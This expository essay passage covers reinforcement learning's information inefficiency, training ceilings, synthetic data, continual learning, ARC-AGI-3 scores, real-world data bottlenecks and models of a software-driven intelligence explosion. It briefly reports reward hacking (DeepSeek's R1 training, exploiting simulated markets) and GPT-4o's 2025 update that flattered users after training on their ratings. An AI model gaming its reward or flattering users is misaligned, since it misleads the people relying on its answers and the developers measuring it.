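The gains were mostly in subjects with checkable answers. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and general questions. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added human-style examples and a second neural network that scored answers for helpfulness. But a model can learn to get high scores from such a network without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. It had enough compute to use them for longer, but found that this could lead to reward hacking,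 which would have made the model worse.

### How little one result can teach

A model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single result. The philosopher Toby Ord works out what this costs in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. For most of pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from. A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit, and it gives that much only if the model succeeds half the time. If the chance of success is p, the average information in a result is

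−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits

With a 1% chance of success, this is only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure is hardly news.

If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than in pretraining. A long programming task can take a million tokens, which makes it 3 million times less. Ord gives the overall range as 1,000 to 1,000,000, and expects the problem to get worse as developers train models on longer projects. He quotes the writer Steve Newman, who says that learning one bit per month from month-long projects is a slow way to make progress.

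Ord adds two qualifications. A developer can give partial credit for partial success, which provides more information per attempt. Bits also differ in value. It is nearly always worth knowing whether a solution worked, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little, and pretraining data is full of such comments. These qualifications seem important, since reinforcement learning has clearly worked much better than the ratio alone would suggest.

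Ord thinks reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at the games they practised, but practice at one video game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Ord expects something similar with language models. Pretraining taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 many abilities that nobody had planned, and he thinks further reinforcement learning will produce fewer of these surprises.

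R1-Zero shows that a little information can make a large difference. Its 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, or about two thirds of a megabyte. That seems too little to learn competition mathematics from scratch. The model probably already had most of the necessary knowledge and methods from pretraining, and learned when to use them.

### A ceiling on practice

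Khatri and colleagues measured how far performance rises as developers spend more compute on this kind of training. They used over 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised about 52,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 others. The share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R is the share of problems solved, R0 is that share at the start, and A is its ceiling. M is the amount of compute that brings half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using nine times M brings 90% of the possible gain, and 99 times M brings 99%. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000.

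The ceiling depends on the method. Doing the network's last calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while several other popular changes only helped the model approach it faster. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

The formula applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so it doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general. Khatri and colleagues increased compute by going over the same problems again, and new and harder problems might keep the curve rising. Part of the flattening is also unavoidable, since no model can solve more than 100% of a test. Still, the runs show that extra compute eventually brings very little unless something else improves with it, as also happens when a developer keeps training on the same text.

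Frontier models provide less evidence because developers publish little about them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning compute must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Both points are fair, so Ord's figure is best treated as a rough warning.

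### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues started a dispute in 2025 with a test in which models attempted the same problems many times. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. The training seemed to make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, though they no longer found some others.

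For example, suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. With one attempt at each problem, it solves about one of them, but with 1,024 attempts at each, it solves practically all of them. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its first-attempt score has risen from 1% to 60%, while its score over 1,024 attempts has fallen from about 100% to 60%.

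Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 after training both on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics they mostly found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. On a puzzle called BoxNet, though, Qwen's first-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score over 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Gains of this kind tended to be largest where the original model had rarely succeeded. The choice of problems also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training reversed its effect on the model's score over many attempts at a programming test.

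They also compared the models' strategies. Over 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the original Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question, and the trained model used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that appeared in none of the original's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original's attempts compared every pair of items, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster search.

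Sixteen attempts are too few to prove that training created new strategies. If the original model used a strategy 5% of the time, it would have a 44% chance (0.95^16) of never using it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower its score over many attempts. Their experiments are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it.

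The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one may matter less than it seems. AlphaZero started by playing random moves, which could in principle produce any game of chess, including its best later games. In that sense, training only made it more likely to do what it could already do. But a model that goes from solving a problem once in a million attempts to solving it half the time has, in practice, gained a new ability.

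A more important limit is how rare successes can be before training fails to find them. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6% of the time. More compute allows more attempts, and easier problems can prepare the model for harder ones. But without easier problems, the model would need an impractical amount of practice to learn a skill far beyond its present level.

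### Text written by models

Developers can also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Unless developers have something to check it against, this text can't add facts about the world that the model that wrote it hadn't already learned. It can still help a second model learn more from the same facts. Kim and colleagues, for instance, gave one model most of the benefit of eight by training it on extra text that the eight had written.

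One track of the 2025 BabyLM competition tested a version of this by letting small models learn from a larger one, which could correct or score their writing or supply new text. In the winning entry, the small model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that this approach was not yet as effective as training on natural text, even though the larger model had seen thousands of times more text than the small one.

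Training repeatedly on unchecked model-generated text can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each new model trains on the raw output of the one before, unusual cases disappear first and the text gradually loses its variety. Mixing in the original human text reduces the problem.

Checking the text a model generates makes it much more useful as training data. If a program tests every solution the model writes and discards the failures, the test adds information the model didn't have about which of its ideas work. Synthetic data can therefore improve a model most in subjects where a computer can run the tests.

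### Tasks that can't be replayed

Even a reliable test is of limited use if a model can't take it many times. Patel makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, where he calls this repeatability "grindability". A developer can make a thousand identical copies of a programming project, let the model work on all of them at once, and compare the results. Because the copies start out the same, differences in the outcome come from what the model did.

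Patel's main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs and websites through the screen. Success is usually easy to check, for example by seeing whether an order went through, but he finds that progress has been much slower than in programming. One reason is that a thousand copies of a model can't practise buying the same item from Amazon, because the company would notice and block them. Developers get around this by building imitations of popular websites, but that takes a lot of human work. He also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual material in pretraining.

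Scores on computer use have risen quickly. People score about 72% on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a desktop computer. Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than a year later, and newer models have probably passed the human figure. On balance, this supports Patel's explanation, because OSWorld runs on simulated computers that a developer can copy and reset at will. He expects computer use in general to improve a great deal once models can themselves build accurate imitations of websites.

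Compute cannot generate experience in this way for other skills. Patel asks how a model would practise building a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can then go back and change one decision to see whether it made the difference. Even if a developer could run 1,000 real companies at a time and learn after six months whether each had succeeded, matching the 5.3 million attempts that R1-Zero made would take more than 2,600 years.

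A simulated market would be faster, but its customers would behave as its designers thought customers behave. A model could practise there for millions of simulated years and become very good at selling to simulated customers, but not necessarily to real ones. It might also learn to exploit the designers' mistakes, which is another form of reward hacking. Chess doesn't have this problem because its rules define the game completely, so a program can simulate it exactly.

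The laboratories are betting that they don't need a simulator for every job. According to Patel, they hope that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will learn general skills, such as planning, recovering from mistakes and working things out from new information, and apply them to tasks it could never practise. If they are right, experience generated with compute in one field could be useful in another.

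The experiments by Cheng and colleagues give this idea only partial support. Training on mathematics always improved results in mathematics, but results in other subjects sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. On many tests outside mathematics, training Qwen and Gemma on the same problems raised one model's score and lowered the other's. The experiments used fairly small models and only 200 training steps on one or two subjects, so they provide little evidence of what a much broader programme could achieve.

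In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three people who train AI models what technical obstacle might still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or training environment, but a lasting gap between simulation and reality limits its use elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely, because skills learned through reinforcement learning already carry over to some extent in practice.

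## Learning from the world after training

The gap between simulation and reality would matter less if models kept learning after deployment. A deployed model deals with real customers, broken software and incomplete instructions, which simulators mostly leave out. But most models learn nothing lasting from this experience, because their developers freeze the parameters when training ends.

### Why developers freeze the parameters

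Companies stop models from learning after release partly for practical reasons. A company can test a fixed model before release and go back to the previous one if something goes wrong, but a model that changed every hour would need testing every hour. Customers also type in private information, and a model that learned from one firm's contracts might repeat them to a competitor. Some users would deliberately teach the model to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist insults.

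The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new loses what it knew. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits, and then to add two. It learned to add two easily, but after a single round of practice on those problems it could no longer add one properly.

A network with only two parameters is enough to show how this happens. Suppose its output for the inputs a and b is

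w1 × a + w2 × b

In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right output is 2. Training on this task can end with both parameters at 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right output is 3. Only w1 affects this output, so training on task B raises w1 to 3 and leaves w2 at 1. The network's output for task A is now 4 instead of 2. Setting w1 to 3 and w2 to −1 would solve both tasks, but the training program can't find these values from task B alone.

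Training a model on the old and new tasks together would find weights that work for both, so the usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones. This works, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. AI companies do something similar every time they train a new model, which is why lasting improvements mostly arrive with new releases.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

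Besides forgetting old tasks, a network that keeps training may gradually become worse at learning new ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard training methods have this problem. An earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), describes a test that turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of thing apart. Accuracy was 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no intermediate layers. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each score is for the task the network had just practised.

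The problem appeared across many network designs and training settings. Weight decay, which Kim and colleagues used to get more out of a small amount of text, reduced it considerably. According to Shibhansh Dohare, a network needs a constant supply of new, diverse neurons to keep learning (University of Alberta, 2024). A new network has this diversity because its parameters start out random, and long training seems to use it up.

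The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. After each example, the program gives new random input connections to a tiny fraction of the neurons, chosen from those that contribute least to the network's output. Their output connections are set to zero, so resetting them doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this step, the networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran.

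It is less clear how much plasticity loss matters for large language models. The networks in the tests were small, and no company trains a language model on thousands of unrelated tasks in a row. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found the same problem in a common form of reinforcement learning, where several remedies that had worked elsewhere failed. Keeping a network able to learn also doesn't stop it from forgetting. Replacing the least-used neurons might even make forgetting worse, if some of them hold a skill the network rarely uses.

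### A world too large to simulate

Richard Sutton, who worked on continual backpropagation, argues that a system that stops learning lacks a central part of intelligence. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* in 2025. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* summarises their prediction that AI systems will rely less and less on data from people and improve by interacting with the world.

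Silver and Sutton want systems that learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. They also want rewards to come from results. Someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it can only reward what already looks right to her, but if people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the system can discover a recipe that no expert would have approved. A health assistant could likewise learn from a user's sleep and heart rate over several months. Such rewards arrive late, though, because baking a cake takes much longer than judging its recipe.

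Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises an interview in which they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, every model of the world is an approximation that a system has to keep updating.

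A limited model that keeps adjusting to its surroundings can do much better than the same model fixed in advance, even if the world never changes. For example, a learner that can only draw straight lines might have to approximate the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 10. The best single line is off by up to 12.5. But if the learner draws a new line for each stretch of length 1 as it moves along, it can keep the error to 0.125 or less.

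A learner that could draw curves wouldn't need to adjust, so the argument depends on the world being too complicated for any model that people can afford to build. That seems true of economies and human societies, which contain other learners. Synthetic data can still be useful, since a model that has practised in simulation may need far fewer corrections later, and simulated practice has worked very well in mathematics and programming. The hypothesis is a good reason to expect that learning must continue, but it leaves open how much a system must learn after training and whether the new knowledge has to go into its parameters.

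Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That claim goes well beyond the published ImageNet experiment, which measured how well networks learned new tasks but not how much they forgot old ones.

### Learning without changing the parameters

Many people at the AI laboratories think that models can do without lasting updates to their parameters. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job explains their argument, then disputes it. People often say that a new employee isn't worth her salary for the first six months because she is still learning how the company works. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window, the text it can take into account at once, it could learn the same things through in-context learning, without changing its parameters.

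Patel estimates that a person hears or reads five or six million words in half a year. Several commercial models already have context windows of about a million tokens, so one large enough for those words isn't far off. Including everything the person sees and feels could bring the total to nearly 3 billion tokens.

Patel gives several reasons why longer windows won't be enough. A model has to store data for every token in its context, and in the standard design it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so a window six times as long requires six times as many comparisons per token. People compress their experience instead of keeping a complete record, and Patel thinks this helps them generalise. Models also tend to do worse as their context fills up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than customers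 use. Patel takes the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

He is most concerned about waste. By his figures, 30 to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to inference, which does almost nothing to improve the model, even though use reveals what customers want and which mistakes the model makes. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship.

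Patel's argument doesn't rule out a middle way, in which a model writes notes for itself, searches them later and keeps only a short summary in its context. This compresses experience without changing any parameters, and the notes can outlast the session. Tests on a set of video games have partly shown how well this works.

### Working out unfamiliar games

François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion was impossible, later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to measure how efficiently AI systems acquire new skills. Its benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of small puzzle games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later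 ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers considered two games too similar if they found one program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that nobody could win any level after the first by luck.

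*Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for official tests and 55 for competitions. For each level, the score compares the AI system's number of actions with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that needs twice as many as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

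This makes ARC-AGI-3 a test of how far compute can replace experience. When it launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. These are later official scores:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
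| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from a press account, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and most of the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The same models, with the same parameters, produced both columns, but the harnesses differ in what they let a model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version.

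In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

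According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. The standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more relevant to whether a model can learn without changing its parameters, because a model that forgets its own reasoning after every move is badly handicapped. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

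With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. The result seriously undermines the claim that machines with fixed parameters always need far more experience than people to learn something new. Patel's figures on sample efficiency are about training, so they don't apply here.

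The model used a lot of compute to do this. ARC Prize puts the cost of the 99.9% run at about $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. It paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Astra used some of that compute to work out a compact notation for each game, in which it recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned next moves.

Better memory doesn't explain the whole rise since March. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar settings in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, so GPT-6 Astra must also be better at this kind of learning, presumably because of its training. A more elaborate harness can make up for some of the difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far, and plan with it. They report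 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, but they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the score.

There are other reasons for caution. Chollet's group believes developers, intentionally or not, trained earlier models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2, and the same could happen with games. Some of the early failures may also have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in text as closely as possible. People had been more efficient than models on the original games, but not on the text versions. This suggests that models had trouble seeing the grids, though five games is a very small sample. The 100% mark is also higher than a typical person's score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, partly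 because the baseline leaves out people who gave up.

ARC-AGI-3 is also an easy world to learn in. Its rules are exact and never change, the game pauses while the player thinks, and most games take a person only a few minutes. ARC Prize acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. It also doesn't require a model to retain anything between sessions. The model's parameters are the same after 54 games as before the first, so the benchmark tests learning within a session but not whether that learning lasts.

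### Pooling what copies learn

Lasting learning would be more valuable in a machine than in a person, because machines can share it. If 100,000 copies of a model work for an hour, together they gather 100,000 hours of experience, or more than eleven years. The model's owner could in principle train one set of parameters on all of that experience and install the result in every copy the same evening.

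In-context learning alone doesn't combine what different copies of a model learn. Each copy learns from its own session, and what it has learned disappears when the session ends unless it writes notes for the others. Shared notes would help, but 100,000 copies can write far more in a day than any of them could read. Training compresses all of that experience into a fixed number of parameters, which is the best argument for Patel's view that lessons have to go back into the model.

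Pooling also has a limit. After an hour, 100,000 copies that started the same job have eleven years of combined experience, all of it from the first hour of the job. They know a great deal about that hour, but none of them has seen a mistake from the first week come to light in the second month.

One company has measured what a model can gain from its users. Cursor makes a programming tool called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. In 2025 it described how it trains the model on whether users accept the suggestions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

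0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being useful. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher. It could release a new version and collect data for the next within about two hours.

This is a real gain from deployment, but the conditions were favourable because Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and each user's reaction arrived within seconds. Part of the gain came from suggesting code less often, which is useful but doesn't mean the model got better at programming. The comparison with the old model also can't show how much the same training would have achieved without users' data.

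Feedback from users can also train a model to behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later said that one likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People gave high ratings to answers they liked, and the ratings didn't show whether those answers had helped them.

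### When the result takes years

More copies of an AI system can collect experience faster when many trials can run at the same time. They don't make any single trial finish sooner, which is Kelly's point about "Thinkism". In most real problems, only some of the work can run in parallel.

Suppose a factory wants to know the highest temperature at which a material survives for a month, out of about a million possible settings. A researcher with one oven can test the middle of the range, wait a month, then test the middle of the half that remains, and so on. She needs 20 tests, which take 20 months. With 999 ovens, she can divide the range into 1,000 parts in each round and finish in two months. With a million ovens, she can finish in one month. Adding more ovens can't make the search any shorter, because each test takes a month.

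The same reasoning gives a minimum for any skill that a system has to learn from results:

time needed ≥ rounds × delay per round

Here a round is a set of trials that can't start until the results of the previous set arrive. A better learner needs fewer rounds, and running more copies can reduce the number further, but how long the results take depends on the task. If a skill takes 12 rounds, a system can learn it in 12 minutes when each round's results take a minute, but needs 60 years when they take five years.

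In a five-year drug trial, a million extra patients would make the first-year results extremely precise but would provide no direct evidence about the fifth year. The ovens in the example would also cost money. Copies of a model are cheap to make, but each experiment in the world needs its own equipment, patients or field.

### Whether the wait would slow an explosion

In July 2026 Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reported an argument that delays of this kind would slow an intelligence explosion considerably. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that AI research itself takes many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and running computer clusters the size of small cities. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies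 that nobody has done. Reed thinks greater sample efficiency can't help a system learn from data that don't exist.

Companies could start collecting the data. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips, wearing a camera and explaining each step aloud. He expects this would take months, the first attempt wouldn't work, and researchers would then need more time to learn how to use the recordings. These delays might lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, already sees a similar shortage. Building environments in which models learn to resist malicious instructions requires experts in such attacks, and only a limited number are available to hire. He says going too fast would "just produce slop".

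In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. One reason they give is that AI systems can learn many important tasks only by doing them, and people won't let them learn freely where mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of self-driving cars, which developers had to show were safe on a small scale before they could expand testing and collect the data needed for further improvement.

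Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives the main reply in Transformer. He argues that much better learning methods must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI systems use. He thinks automated researchers would probably find one quickly. A system that could rapidly learn law, games and drug discovery from digital material would have a general ability to learn, and might need only a little real-world data for each new job. He also expects companies to pay for whatever data is missing. By some guesses, they already use about 20% of their compute to produce their own data.

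The human example shows that such a learning method is possible, but it is weak evidence that anyone will find it soon. It also supports Reed in one respect, since people are excellent learners and still take years to become good researchers, partly because they have to wait to see how their projects turn out.

Davidson's view that digital training will carry over to the physical world has some recent support. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. In Anthropic's video, robots controlled by the model solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. The model also did better than most specialised systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This evidence comes from the company that sells the model, and testing it on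 tasks picked for a video favours it, but this is the kind of transfer that sceptics of purely digital training doubted.

Reed's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's apply most clearly to work outside the laboratories. A company that uses its own model for AI research doesn't have to persuade customers or wait for a transport regulator, and it can record everything its researchers type. Reed's TSMC example concerns making chips, which an intelligence explosion driven by software alone wouldn't require. His point about research judgement is harder to answer. A small training run gives a result within hours but can mislead, and a large run can take months. If learning to tell good ideas from bad ones takes a dozen large runs one after another, even a very fast learner would need years.

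## Whether AI research can speed itself up on fixed compute

Many current projections of an intelligence explosion assume a fixed stock of chips, which long training runs occupy. Designing a chip and building a factory to make it take years, but a laboratory can start using a better training method almost at once. Forecasters therefore ask whether there could be a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating on the chips a company already owns. Moravec and Kurzweil expected growing hardware to bring about intelligence, but in the newer projections compute is mainly a possible constraint.

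### More researchers against harder ideas

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI systems can do all the work of a leading AI company's remote research staff. From then on, better software allows more research. If a new method halves the compute needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

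A toy model shows how the two effects compete. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes three months and the third takes four and a half, so progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and even an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

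Eth and Davidson express this with a parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the work ever done in the field, including work people did before automation. Software progress includes gains in capability as well as efficiency, so a more capable model counts as a doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies of the old one would.

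For software to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, with twice as many researchers to do it:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Suppose AI does all the research, nothing is lost when more researchers work in parallel, and the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last but only 0.89 times as long. The first four doublings take 12, 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months, and infinitely many would fit into about nine years. With r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so the first four take 12, 14.3, 17 and 20.2 months, and the total time grows without limit.

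| Improvement in software | Years with r = 1.2 | Years with r = 1 | Years with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 4.0 | 5 | 7.3 |
| about 1,000-fold | 6.3 | 10 | 24.6 |
| about 1,000,000-fold | 8.3 | 20 | 164 |

Yudkowsky's 1996 series worked the same way, but with faster chips instead of better programs. The software series can't reach infinity either, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and r must fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson think the limit is far off, since a child seems to learn with much less computation than today's models use.

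The initial speed matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson guess that the first doubling after full automation might take one month, because a company could run an enormous number of automated researchers. All the times in the table would then be 12 times shorter. With r = 1.2, the series of doublings would end after about nine months. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but with r = 0.8 software would still improve 32-fold in a little over seven months as progress slowed.

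The assumption about parallel work is optimistic, because researchers duplicate each other's efforts and some steps have to wait for others. If doubling the workforce raised useful output by only 41%, with r still at 1.2, each doubling would take 0.94 times as long as the last, and the whole series would last nearly 18 years. The same correction makes the slowdown more gradual when r is below 1.

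### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before any automation by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative research has grown. If efficiency triples in a year while cumulative research doubles, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of this kind, mostly from Epoch AI. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way to find the best plan under fixed constraints) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The estimate of 1.6 for reinforcement learning measures sample efficiency, so it is less relevant to how many researchers a set of chips can run.

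Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess for r to about 1 to 4, because better ways of using a trained model and capability gains that efficiency measures miss might each double it. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more compute. These corrections are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other. They estimate a 30 to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

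Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r from three subfields of AI research. The paper's 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eth and Davidson. They calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

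That is much faster than the nine-year series. Under the simple formula above, for a tenfold speed-up within 18 months, the first doubling has to take roughly two months if r is 1.2, or nearly six months if r is 1.9. So the result depends both on r and on automated research being fast from the start.

The newer estimates also come from years of growing experiment compute, so r on fixed compute could again be lower.

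### Can thinking replace experiments?

Experiments use a lot of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that the other 90% went to training that didn't directly produce a released model. An automated workforce a thousand times larger would have to share the same compute.

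How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists describe with an elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, research can keep growing on more labour alone. When σ is below 1, the input that stays fixed eventually sets a ceiling. If labour and compute start at 1 and matter equally, a standard formula for research effort is

effort = (0.5 × compute^p + 0.5 × labour^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

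This formula doesn't work at σ = 1, where effort is instead the square root of the product of compute and labour. Suppose automation multiplies labour by 1,000 and compute stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times |

If σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the research effort. As σ approaches zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also buys more compute.

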